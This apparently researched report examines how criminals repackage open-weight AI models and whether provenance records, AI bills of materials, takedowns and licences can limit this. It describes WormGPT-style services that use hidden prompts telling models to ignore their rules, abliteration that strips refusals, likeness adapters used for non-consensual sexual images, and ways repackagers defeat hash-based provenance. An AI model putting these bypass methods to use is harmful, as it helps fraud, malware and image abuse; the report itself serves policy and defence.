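# Provenance tracking, takedowns and licences as limits on criminal use of open AI models

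## Open models and how criminals repackage them

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, as files that anyone can download. People with the files can run the model on their own hardware, change it and share the changed version. Large families of open-weight language models include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral AI's models, and Stable Diffusion is a widely used family of image generators. Companies, universities and hobbyists choose open-weight models because the files are usually free, their data stays on their own machines, and no supplier can withdraw or change their copy.

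The same properties suit criminals. Malware sellers, fraudsters and people who make sexual images of others without consent take open components, alter or relabel them, and use or sell the result. Apart from persuading developers not to publish, there are three main ways to limit this. Provenance tracking records where a component came from and what its makers did to it. Takedowns remove a model or code repository from the site that hosts it. Licences set legal conditions on use, and some AI model licences forbid specific harmful uses. Software developers and hosting sites relied on all three before anyone applied them to AI models. How well they work for AI models depends on what an open model is and what criminals do with it.

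### Weights, derivatives and hosting platforms

A closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, stays on its developer's servers. Customers send requests through a website or an API (application programming interface, which lets one program call another), so the developer can read and filter the requests, close an account, or retire the model. A developer that publishes a model's weights loses these controls over every copy in circulation. It has usually trained the model to refuse harmful requests before release, as developers of closed models do, but the refusals depend on the weights, which anyone with a copy can edit.

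A model made from another model is a derivative. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, describe the common ways of making one:

- Fine-tuning continues the training on data of the user's choosing. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. Cheaper methods freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones. With the best-known of these, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the result is an adapter, a small file that does nothing alone and changes what the base model produces when the two run together.
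- Merging combines the weights of several models into one, without new training data.
- Compression shrinks a model so that it needs less memory. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight less precisely.

People can also edit a model's weights directly. The most important kind of edit here is abliteration, which removes the model's ability to refuse and needs no further training.

Compression may be the most awkward item on this list for anyone trying to police models. A compressed copy behaves much like its original, but the file is different, so its hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file) will not match the original's. People can also make derivatives of derivatives. For example, one person can fine-tune a model, a second can merge the result with another model, and a third can compress the merged model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the Hugging Face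 platform, found that 7% of model downloads go to models at least two derivations away from the original.

Hugging Face is the main hosting platform for open-weight models, with about 700,000 of them by June 2024, according to Lin and colleagues. Each model has a repository containing its files and a "model card", a page where the uploader can state what the model is for, what it derives from and what data went into it. Uploaders often leave much of the card blank. GitHub is the main platform for program code, and Civitai for image models and adapters. Ollama runs a registry from which users can install a language model with a single command.

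Hugging Face also runs models itself, in hosted apps called Spaces. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design*, an investigation of the platform's part in non-consensual intimate imagery, reports that Spaces has almost no safeguards. A platform could filter requests to a model it runs, much as the developer of a closed model does, but it has no further contact with a model file after someone downloads it.

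### Why nobody can recall a published file

A downloaded model is a complete working copy that runs without a connection to the developer or the platform, so neither can revoke access or force an update. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that once weights are released, the developer permanently loses its options for control, and copies can run on private systems that no one can monitor. Deleting the repository only stops new downloads from that one address.

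Other people's copies then keep the model available. The fullest measurement is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) by the security firm 10a Labs, which counted language models on Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards. Between January 2024 and early March 2026, it found 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies, about 2.4 copies for each original. It identified at least 1,055 producers and at least 1,011 redistributors. The two groups were mostly different people, with only 24% of producers also redistributing, and there was no visible coordination between them. Some redistributors take requests from users who need a model in a format that fits their computer. If Hugging Face removes a producer's repository, copies remain under other accounts, in other formats, and on registries that Hugging Face does not control. Using earlier data, Lin and colleagues found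 that a third of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face had already spread to five other platforms.

Image models can also stay available after platforms remove them. Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026), in *From Celebrities to Anyone*, followed links to sexually explicit models that users shared on one 4chan message board. Of these links, 98.7% led to a single archive site that keeps models other platforms have removed. Almost every model there had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai. For 63% of them, the original platform had deleted the model at least once, but it could still be downloaded through another link. The sample consists of models that a community cared enough to share, so the 63% figure can't be applied to all deleted models, but it does suggest that those in demand tend to remain available.

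### Four forms of repackaging

"Criminal use of open models" covers several activities that have little in common technically. Criminal repackaging, meaning the alteration, wrapping or imitation of an open component in order to commit crime with it or sell it for crime, takes four forms:

1. A paid service wrapped around an otherwise unmodified model. The seller adds a chat window, a brand and a set of hidden instructions, and charges for access.
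2. A derivative stripped of its safeguards, by abliteration or by fine-tuning, so that it answers requests the original would refuse.
3. A derivative trained for one harm, such as an adapter that reproduces a real person's likeness for use in sexual images.
4. An impostor package, which imitates a known model or tool and carries malware. Its victim is the person who downloads it.

Criminals can combine these forms, and many sellers have wrapped a stripped derivative in a paid service. The forms should still be considered separately because a control that works on one may not work at all on another. For instance, an unmodified model inside a paid service has a clean provenance record. Attackers have placed impostor packages on Hugging Face and other sites, but such packages are an old problem in software security with established defences. The evidence on the other three forms is newer and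 more scattered.

### Paid services: the Malla study

The first systematic study of criminal AI services dates from 2023, which is old for this field, but nobody has since looked inside as many of them. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings, posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, for products built on large language models. "Malla" is their shorthand for malicious LLM applications. They found 25 such listings, on five of the nine markets, advertising 14 services. Sellers most often promised malicious code, followed by phishing emails and scam websites.

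The researchers then tried to obtain the services and got nine, two as free samples and seven by paying. One seller became suspicious of their questions and refused to sell, and three services, including WormGPT, never delivered the access the researchers had paid for. WormGPT was the most notorious brand of the period, and two cryptocurrency addresses tied to it received $28,325 in under two months. So at least some sellers in this market were defrauding other criminals.

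Besides the commercial services, the study examined free ones on Poe and FlowGPT, sites where users publish chatbots built on other companies' models. The team searched both sites for bots advertised for malicious purposes, asked each one for malicious code, phishing emails and scam pages, and kept those that produced a usable result at least once in three tries. That left 198 bots, 125 on Poe and 73 on FlowGPT.

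The 198 hosted projects ran on five backend models, according to their hosting pages. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 powered 174 projects, an early Claude model 14, GPT-4 six and another Claude model two. Only two projects ran on an open-weight model, a role-play derivative of Meta's Llama.

Identifying the models behind the commercial services took more work. When a seller supplied source code, the researchers found the model's name in it. They monitored network traffic for services on the web and checked the page of one hosted on Poe. Three services remained uncertain, so the researchers built a classifier for them. They sent the same 20 requests for malicious code to six candidate models, repeatedly and at varying settings, collected 15,114 responses, and trained a neural network to identify which model wrote each response. It reached a precision and recall of 0.87. Its results for the three services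 matched the sellers' advertising or the clues in the traffic. However, the classifier can only choose among the six candidates, so it would have misidentified a service built on any other model.

The criminal market in 2023 relied mostly on misusing closed models. According to the study, six of the seven services with an identified backend ran on OpenAI's models, and one ran on an uncensored derivative of Llama 2. The other two of the nine services relied on jailbreak prompts, which get a model to ignore its own rules.

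On 4 January 2024 OpenAI retired two old models, and three of the nine services stopped working. The retirement was routine and seems not to have been aimed at crime. Two more services disappeared when their websites went down. The service built on the Llama derivative was among the four still working in March 2024. One surviving service is weak evidence, but the owner of a closed model can switch it off, and nobody could have done that to the Llama derivative. Reporting the findings to Poe and FlowGPT achieved less. Months later, 87 of the 125 projects on Poe and 63 of the 73 on FlowGPT were still up, as were 24 of the 25 market listings.

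In 2023, closed models were preferable for a good reason, since they performed better. Lin and colleagues found that the retired OpenAI models beat the two open-weight derivatives at malicious code and phishing. That reason has weakened. By May 2026, the International AI Safety Report put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report.

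### WormGPT's successors and the market in 2026

The original WormGPT appeared in June 2023 and ran on an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. It closed within months, after a journalist exposed its author, but the name remained in use.

In 2025 Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks got access to two later products sold under the WormGPT name on BreachForums, a criminal forum. CyberScoop's *Researchers say AI hacking tools sold online were powered by Grok, Mixtral* reports that he got both to output their hidden instructions, which revealed the underlying models. A variant advertised in February 2025 was a wrapper around Grok, xAI's closed model. One from October 2024 ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from Mistral AI. A year's licence cost around €550 and a private installation as much as €5,000. This way of identifying the model is quick and easy, but it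 works only if the seller has left the model's name in the instructions, and a more careful seller would leave it out.

Nothing in the reporting suggests that either seller had changed any weights. Both used instructions that told the model to disregard its rules, so the Mixtral variant belongs to the first form of repackaging. Controls on open weights don't apply to the Grok variant. The Record's *Researchers say cybercriminals are using jailbroken AI tools from Mistral and xAI* describes the practical consequences. xAI could look for the seller's instructions in its traffic and revoke the access keys, although Simonovich expected a cat-and-mouse game. Anyone with a copy of Mixtral can run it on a private server and sell access from there, and Mistral AI has no keys to revoke.

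A year later the market had grown, but Rapid7's *Criminal AI-as-a-Service in 2026* (2026), a security firm's survey of underground offerings, found few signs of criminals building their own foundation models. They sell jailbreaks, wrappers around commercial services, fine-tuned open-weight models, and combinations of these. Many brands are short-lived because sellers drop a name to avoid a takedown or to start again after a service fails. The products now called WormGPT share no code with the original. Rapid7 also describes a large and, in its view, underappreciated trade in stolen accounts and hijacked API keys for mainstream AI services, which attackers can use instead of open models.

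The threat also comes from people who don't buy "criminal AI". On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used agentic frameworks, software that lets a model plan and carry out a series of steps on its own. Developers had written these frameworks for red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The agency said attackers' costs had fallen because the frameworks were widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen (NCSC, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*).

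An earlier NCSC assessment had called it almost certain that most cyber threat groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models, and in 2026 they evidently had access to both. Even a perfect control on open weights would therefore not stop the resellers. Nobody has published what share of attacks uses each kind of model, and knowing that would help considerably in judging how useful such a control would be.

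### Stripped models: what the counts measure

The second form of repackaging has grown fastest. Hugging Face listed about 600 abliterated models in 2024 and more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WYSU. Automation explains much of this growth. Removing a model's refusals took some expertise until a free tool released in late 2025 made it nearly effortless. 10a Labs found that producers released about 89 new uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the tool came out and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

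Other counts are higher, mainly because they cover different things. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories of safety-modified models. According to its abstract, unmodified models complied with an average of 19.2% of a set of unsafe prompts, and modified ones with substantially more. The 10a Labs total of 12,360 repositories includes compressed copies, merged models and datasets. Lin and colleagues' 2025 study counted 11,598 "uncensored" models, but its definition includes any model without proper safeguards, even base models that never had any. The most downloaded model in its collection, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral AI's own first release, which no one had repackaged.

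It is also unclear how much of this is connected to crime. WYSU's report lists lawful uses, including security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. The developer of the automated tool told NPR that AI models are tools and that a handful of companies should not decide what is acceptable for everyone. 10a Labs found that a commercial AI service openly commissioned one uncensored model, which volunteers redistributed 73 times. At least one WormGPT clone later appeared among the programs that use the company's products.

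The programs people build with uncensored models are the best available evidence of what they want the models for. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the missing safeguards, and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, followed by cybersecurity tools and document processing. In 2025, Lin and colleagues searched public directories of AI tools and traced 52 web applications to uncensored models. They also found 32 relevant listings on three underground forums, where experienced users were teaching newcomers to build substitutes for the paid services. Their four categories of "cybercriminal" activity include sexual role-play and sexual storytelling, much of which is lawful when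 it concerns fictional adults, so the 52 applications may not all be criminal.

Together, these figures show that stripped models are plentiful and easy to get, and that some criminals use them. They don't measure what proportion of users are criminals, and better counts of repositories won't either, because the models run offline on people's own computers.

### Adapters, face swaps and ordinary parts

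The harm is much less ambiguous in the third form. "Nudification" uses AI to turn a picture of a real, clothed person into a sexual image without that person's consent. Cui and colleagues collected 41 days of posts, from late January to early March 2026, from a 4chan board dedicated to such requests and found 24,105 images and videos of this kind. They used a commercial detector that guesses which model produced an image, and attributed 42.4% of the fully synthetic images to the Stable Diffusion family and 66.5% of the videos to Wan, an open-weight video model.

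Those are general-purpose models, and adapters specialise them. Users of the board had shared working links to 4,216 fine-tuned models. Publishers described 1,451 of these as sexually explicit, and 864 of those were adapters each made to reproduce a particular person. When the researchers could identify a name in the title, it was nearly always a famous woman's; they counted 492 different targets. An adapter of a named individual is about as clear a case as a hosting platform will see, because the file exists to reproduce one person and its title often includes that person's name.

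Abuse is moving away from adapters. In the 4chan sample, 55.8% of the material showed people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies of other sites. Cui and colleagues explain that training an adapter takes several clear photographs, which makes famous people easier targets, whereas newer image-to-video models need only one photograph and no adapter of the person. An offence that once required a purpose-built derivative now often requires only a general model, sometimes fine-tuned for sexual content without naming anyone, so platforms have less to find.

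Commercial apps carry this further and contain no suspicious component. *Dual-Use AI Face Swap Apps Are Mostly Unsafe* (Daffalla, Chao and Zeng, 2026) points out that nudification apps use common image-editing techniques. These include face swapping, which novelty apps offer for joke pictures, and inpainting, the replacement of part of an image with generated content, which Photoshop sells as "generative fill". Apple and Google have removed many apps that advertised nudification. The researchers examined whether apps that don't advertise it could do the same job. They collected 420 apps by searching the two companies' stores for "face swap", found 155 that would swap a face between any two pictures the user supplied, and tested each of these with AI-generated images. Seventy per cent had no technical safeguard against nude results (80% on Apple's store, 59% on Google's), though none described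 itself as a nudification app.

That is a clear case of dual use, because the component is lawful, the app is lawful in most places, and the offence depends on which photograph the user chooses. A bill of materials (a full list of components) for such an app would look the same as one for a harmless app, because the app is harmless until someone misuses it. A filter on the output separates the two, and the app maker decides whether to add one. Some people also organise demand. *It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of the forums that sustain this abuse, lists several roles that people play there, including a "promoter" who advertises nudification products to the others.

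### What a control has to do

Provenance tools help people who want to know what they are running. A bank that installs a language model will check a signature or read a list of components to make sure the file is the one the developer released, because a bad file would hurt the bank. The target of an impostor package has the same reason to check, so provenance tools are useful against impostors.

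In the first three forms of repackaging, the person holding the component is the offender. The seller of the Mixtral variant knew it was Mixtral, and someone who installs an abliterated model chooses it because its refusals have been removed. An accurate record of the component's origin would not change what either of them does, and neither has any reason to keep one for the benefit of others.

Records can still help outsiders, at least for now. Lin and colleagues found their 11,598 models using information that uploaders had volunteered. They drew a graph of 17,104 models, linking each to its declared source models and datasets, and used 1,218 models already known to be uncensored to infer the status of the rest. They checked a random sample of 84 flagged models, and all were uncensored. The method worked because most uploaders openly named the parent model to attract users. If a declared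 parent became grounds for removal, uploaders would probably stop naming it.

To constrain an offender who doesn't want to be constrained, a control has to achieve three things, and each can fail separately.

Somebody other than the offender must first detect the misuse. The developer of a closed model can do this because it sees the requests, but when an open-weight model runs on a private machine, it has to be someone who comes across the repository, the advertisement or the output. The Malla researchers needed months, a budget for purchases and some luck with wary sellers to examine nine services.

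The detection also has to identify something or someone that a platform, a developer or a court can act against. This means the particular derivative and the account that uploaded it, or the person who sells the service. Naming the base model is not enough, because finding that a phishing service runs on Mixtral identifies only a French company that did nothing except publish a model.

Finally, the identification must lead to an action that takes away the offender's account, customers, money or liberty. The effect depends on how easily the offender can replace what is lost. When OpenAI retired two models, three services lost their entire product. Deleting a repository does not affect a seller who already has the file, and it barely hinders a newcomer who can find another copy.

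On a more hopeful reading of the same data, convenience drives much of the use, so a few decisions by two or three platforms could make stripped models much harder to obtain, even if every file still existed somewhere. 10a Labs found that new applications on GitHub rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and that the acceleration began before the surge in new uncensored models. It coincided with the maturing of Ollama's registry, which 43% of the applications mention in their documentation, while 14% mention direct downloads from Hugging Face. One family of models powered 30% of the applications, and three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies. But the timing is only a correlation, and other volunteers could take over the copying. Uncensored models also make up only 6% of the output of one of the three accounts, so closing it would remove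 thousands of ordinary models.

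## Bills of materials for AI models

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Programmers build most software from components that other people wrote, and those components contain others, so a company can run a component for years without knowing it. When someone announces a flaw in that component, the company must first find out whether it is affected.

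In December 2021, for example, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. Organisations around the world had to work out which of their products contained Log4j. An organisation that has an SBOM for every product can search them for the component, but an organisation without SBOMs has to scan its systems or wait for its suppliers to reply.

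A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software. An SBOM for AI would do the same for models and datasets, and would also record which model another model came from. That makes it the most developed proposal for tracking the provenance of open models.

### How SBOMs became policy

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration began working on software bills of materials (SBOMs) with industry in 2018. In May 2021, Executive Order 14028 gave the government 60 days to say what an SBOM must contain. *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (US Department of Commerce, 2021) then set out seven fields for each component: supplier, name, version, any other unique identifiers, its relationship to the software that includes it, the record's author, and the time the record was written. Most of these fields exist so that a program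 can match the component against a database of known vulnerabilities.

In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from 13 other countries replaced that list. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds the component's hash and licence and the record author's signature, among other fields. The 2021 version covered only top-level components, and the new one also covers the components inside them. SBOM authors must now distinguish information they don't have from information they are withholding. CISA wants full coverage so that recipients can conclude that a flaw in an unlisted component does not affect them.

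There is limited evidence that SBOMs speed up the response to flaws. CISA says that they "significantly" improve response time but gives no measurements. Log4Shell was a poor test because it came five months after the first minimum elements for SBOMs were published, when adoption was still immature by CISA's account. Searching a good list is very likely faster than asking suppliers one by one, but the time saved depends on whether the list is accurate and whether the organisation has tools that can search it.

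CISA says that SBOM tools have improved so much since 2021 that recipients can expect correct data. The same guidance does not cover how to check accuracy and completeness, but it suggests that recipients analyse the finished program for components missing from the list. Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues (2025), in *TAIBOM*, still saw a significant lack of mature tools for generating and using SBOMs. Results can differ depending on whether a tool reads the source code, package metadata or the compiled program. CISA now asks authors to record the stage at which they generated the list.

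In January 2026 the White House budget office withdrew its 2022 policy on secure software development and a companion memorandum. In *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*, the office's director, Vought (2026), called the old requirements "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". He cites no data for "unproven", just as CISA cites none for "significantly". Federal agencies must still keep an inventory of their software, and their contracts may require an SBOM on request. For a cloud platform, the SBOM should cover the software running in production.

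The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as CISA notes, requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation. The SBOM must cover at least the top-level components, but manufacturers do not have to publish it. Most of the Act's duties apply from 11 December 2027, although manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. The Act largely exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially, which probably describes most of the derivative models on Hugging Face.

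### The G7 minimum elements for AI

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of the cybersecurity agencies of the G7 countries, published minimum elements for an AI SBOM in collaboration with the European Commission. They supplement the general elements for software. There are 50 of them, in seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM itself: its author and their signature, its version and format, the tool that made it, when and at what stage, and which components include or derive from others |
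| System-level properties | 9 | The AI system as a whole: its name, producer, version and components, how data moves between them, what happens to users' data, and the intended application |
| Models | 13 | Each model's name, identifier, version, date, producer, description, hash, architecture, inputs and outputs, training methods, licence and outside documentation |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's name, content, origin, hash, statistical profile, sensitivity, licence, and any dataset it derives from |
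| Infrastructure | 2 | The software needed to run the system, and a link to a list of its hardware |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures such as filters and access controls, certifications, the producer's security policy, and where to find known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Security test results, such as robustness to manipulation, and operating figures such as uptime |

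The models cluster matters most for tracing derivatives, but it has no separate element for the parent model. The parent belongs under "model description", where the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group gives lineage as one example of what to write, along with intended uses and limitations. A missing parent is easy to overlook because the description can be detailed without naming one. An author can also use the relationship element in the metadata cluster to state that one component largely derives from another.

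There is also no element for recording whether anyone has removed the model's refusals. An honest maker of an abliterated model could mention the removal under the description or the training methods. The security cluster covers protective measures, but its examples include encryption, access controls, filters and training against manipulation, which protect a system and its users from attackers.

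The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says its minimum elements for an AI software bill of materials (SBOM) are "not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts them with parallel duties under the EU AI Act, which will be binding once in effect, and suggests that following the guidance could help companies meet some of those duties. The G7 group also warns that an AI SBOM does little by itself and must be connected to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Using an AI SBOM against misuse would require a comparable database of abusive models and models stripped of their safeguards for scanners to check, and the guidance doesn't propose one.

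### How three formats represent a model's parents

The G7 elements specify what to record but not which file format to use. The two dominant formats for ordinary software, CycloneDX (from the security foundation OWASP) and SPDX (a Linux Foundation project), now also cover AI.

CycloneDX has the clearest place to record a model's parent. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to AI/ML-BOM*, published in March 2026, treats a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model". The component can have a "pedigree" that lists its ancestors. Each ancestor is also a component and can have its own pedigree, so a record can describe a model's full ancestry. The guide tells BOM authors to record fine-tuning, quantization, pruning (the removal of less important weights), conversion between formats, and adapters. A repository that offers several compressed versions of a model can describe each file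 separately. CycloneDX designed the pedigree field for components that people have "forked, repackaged, or modified", so the format can describe criminal repackaging if the repackager cooperates.

SPDX connects elements through named relationships. Version 3.0 includes "trainedOn", which links a model to its training data. SPDX also lists "hasDataFile", which can link software to a model file without implying that the software depends on it. An author can identify a parent model with a general relationship such as "ancestorOf" or "descendantOf", both of which appear in SPDX's *Object Property*, a list from the older version 2.0. The AI-specific rules do not require any of these relationships, so a record can comply without naming a parent model. According to SPDX's *AI*, the specification page for the AI profile, each AI package must have one declared licence and one concluded licence (the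 licence that the record's author believes applies).

TAIBOM (Trusted AI Bill of Materials) is a research design from the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds. Safronov and colleagues divide an AI system into data, code and systems. A training system combines a package of datasets with training code to produce weights. Each item has a signed hash and a link back to the items that produced it, so a later change to any of them is detectable. TAIBOM's designers argue that SPDX and CycloneDX lack these cryptographic links, though they concede that CycloneDX supports hashes, and that model cards are only self-reported descriptions. Their design follows a model from data to deployment but has no separate class for a parent model, which is a gap for open models. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model would have to record the original weights as another kind of data.

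SBOM practice is also difficult to apply to derivative models. CISA now defines a dependency as a component that is necessary for another to operate. An adapter cannot run without its base model, so the base is a dependency. But a fully fine-tuned or abliterated model contains all the weights it needs and runs without the original. A tool that lists only what the software needs to run would therefore record the adapter's base but miss the abliterated model's parent. CISA advises treating copied code as a modified local version of the original and listing it. The same approach would be sensible for derivative models, but someone has to know about the copying first.

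### A worked record

Suppose that a fictional company, Harbour Law Tools, trains an adapter that makes an open base model better at summarising contracts. It publishes the adapter on Hugging Face under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Following the pattern in the OWASP guide, the core of its CycloneDX record might look like this, with the hashes shortened:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
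  "name": "contract-summary-lora",
  "version": "1.0",
  "manufacturer": { "name": "Harbour Law Tools" },
  "supplier": { "name": "Hugging Face" },
  "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ],
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...e07b" } ],
  "pedigree": {
    "ancestors": [ {
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "Example-7B",
      "manufacturer": { "name": "Example Lab" },
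      "licenses": [ { "license": { "id": "Apache-2.0" } } ],
      "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "41ab...c3d8" } ]
    } ]
  },
  "modelCard": {
    "modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [ {
        "type": "dataset",
        "name": "20,000 contracts with summaries"
      } ]
    }
  }
}
```

This record lists who trained the adapter, what they trained it on, which base model it needs and its terms of use. If Example Lab announces a flaw in its base model, anyone who keeps such records can search them to find this adapter. The supplier here is the platform, as in the guide's example. CISA replaced "supplier" with "producer" in its minimum elements because people could not agree on whether "supplier" meant the maker or the distributor. That confusion would be common with open models, because one person often makes a derivative and another redistributes it.

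Now someone downloads the adapter, renames it, and uploads it from a new account without filling in anything else. A tool that generates a record from the new repository has very little to work with:

```json
{
  "type": "machine-learning-model",
  "name": "helper-v3",
  "hashes": [ { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c...e07b" } ]
}
```

This record no longer lists the maker, the base model, the data or the licence, but it is as valid as the first because CycloneDX requires only a type and a name for a component. The hash is the same because renaming a file does not change its contents, so anyone who has the original record can use the hash to connect the two records.

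The repackager can easily break that connection. Storing the weights less precisely, saving them in another format or training the adapter for one more step changes the hash, and then nothing in the new record points to Harbour Law Tools. Users of an adapter still need to know which base model to run it on. The adapter's configuration file usually names the base, and a repackager who deletes the name has to tell users some other way. The repackager can avoid this by merging the adapter into the base model, which produces a complete model that users can run without knowing the base.

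Someone who repackages a model can leave out its bill of materials, because the record is a separate document from the weights file and programs that run models don't check for one. The repackager could also name a false parent model. A signature would prove who vouched for the record and that nobody had changed it since, but not that the record was true. The remaining evidence is in the weights themselves, and researchers have developed lineage tests to identify a parent model from them.

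### How complete the records are

Most records of open models are incomplete for reasons unrelated to crime. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse*, surveyed 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 developers on GitHub who use such models in their own software. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully document more than 80% of the models they release. About two thirds said time pressure always or often gets in the way, while about one in ten said they were often held back because details of the base model were proprietary.

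Respondents could name several obstacles to tracing a model's lineage. Their answers bear directly on whether a bill of materials could be filled in:

| Obstacle | Producers | Consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across platforms | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Base model not documented by its creators | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping adaptations, hard to separate | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| Derivatives not clearly linked to their parents | 36.0% | 22.1% |
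| No standard format for lineage | 34.0% | 27.4% |

These are shares of people who reported a problem, so they don't mean that 36% of models lack a link to their parent. The sample is also small and self-selected. Ajibode and colleagues counted 505,277 active language models from 90,351 contributors on Hugging Face in December 2025, but found public email addresses for fewer than 6,000 of the contributors. About 7% of the producers and 5% of the consumers they invited replied. People who answer a survey about documentation probably care about it more than most, in which case documentation is worse than the results suggest.

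Few people verify the information in these records. Among producers, 60% verify a base model by looking at the platform's tags and model card, and 24% inspect the weights or audit the model by hand. For consumers the figures are 40% and 15%. Only about three in ten in each group trace a model's ancestry beyond its immediate parent. Even when the information exists, consumers may look in the wrong place. For example, most producers put their training settings in a general README file, but more consumers expect them in a separate configuration file than anywhere else. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of the 20 types of information in the survey.

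Better-resourced organisations also struggle. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes three pilot projects at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. In the first, the team produced a detailed template for an AI bill of materials. They found that many entries relied on publishers' statements that nobody could verify, and that filling in the template by hand would not scale. In the second, they completed the record for Meta's Llama 3.3 models while testing the template on the laboratory's own AI platform. Many questions required information that Meta had not published or that the team could not confirm. They concluded that a list of components could not show whether a model was safe to use.

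For the third pilot, Nathanson and colleagues replaced most of the form with automated tests. Their software checked the hash of each file in a compressed version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B and blocked a file in which they had altered a single byte. It also ran the model to look for signs of tampering. When they compared their fields with the two main formats, SPDX 3.0 matched them well on a model's identity and evaluation results, but CycloneDX 1.6 hardly matched them on either. Neither format has an explicit field for evidence from running the model. This is a significant omission for stripped models, because testing whether a model still refuses requests is more direct than checking which models it was derived from.

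### When a missing record could be a warning

AI SBOMs could limit misuse even if criminals never filled them in, provided other people refused to deal with models that have no record. A company buying AI software could demand a list of the models inside it. A cloud provider could ask customers for the record of any model they run on its machines, and an investigator could use hashes to match a file on a seized computer to a public repository. If honest developers routinely supplied records, a model without one would stand out.

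The consumers whom Ajibode and colleagues surveyed said that a mandatory model card template and compulsory disclosure of parent models were among the changes that would help most. One pointed out that Hugging Face already has a format for model cards, so "enforcing it is a small step". The platform would not have to rely on uploaders, because both the G7 and CISA guidance allow someone other than a model's producer to write its record. Hugging Face could create the record at upload, and the free tools that people use to compress and merge models could write the parent's name and hash into the new model. Records are missing mainly because of a lack of time, so automation would probably fill many of the gaps.

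A missing parent declaration is weak evidence that a model is uncensored unless nearly all other models declare theirs. By the 10a Labs count, about 2.3% of the language models on Hugging Face are uncensored. Suppose that all of them hid their parents, and that 40% of other models also lacked a declared parent because their uploaders were busy. Only about one in 18 of the models without a declared parent would then be uncensored, so a platform that treated a missing declaration as suspicious would mostly bother innocent people. If automation cut the share of other models without a declaration to 2%, just over half of the models without one would be uncensored. The 40% and 2% are invented for illustration, but similar figures would lead to the same conclusion.

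Even if a platform requires uploaders to name a model's parent, someone repackaging a model can name a false one, and the platform can reject it only if it can test the claim. The value of requiring records also varies a great deal with what the criminal is doing.

Few people would ask a paid criminal service for a bill of materials, because its customers want phishing emails and have no interest in how the model was made. A cloud provider could require one from the seller, but a wrapper around an unmodified model, such as the Mixtral-based WormGPT, would meet the requirement with an accurate record. A seller who resells access to a closed model has no model file to describe.

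Bills of materials are more promising as a way to reduce the use of stripped models, although not by people who seek them out. A business may unknowingly install a program that runs on an uncensored model. An SBOM with a complete pedigree would reveal this, and a policy against such models would then lead some ordinary customers to stop using them. This works only as long as uploaders keep naming the parent model.

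The bill of materials for an adapter made to reproduce a real person's likeness would list photographs of that person as training data. No one making sexual images without consent will volunteer such incriminating information. A compulsory dataset field might still help, because a platform could remove an adapter for an incomplete record without first proving its purpose. The field would not prevent abuse that needs no such adapter, such as abuse using image-to-video models and face-swap apps.

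Bills of materials are best suited to detecting impostor packages, because the person receiving the file wants to know whether it is genuine. A company that has the real developer's bill of materials can check the file's hash against it before loading the file, and a malicious file under a familiar name will not match. However, an attacker can also copy the bill of materials and replace the hash with the malicious file's, so that the two match. The company therefore needs a signature to prove who wrote the bill of materials.

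## Signatures, attestations and malicious packages

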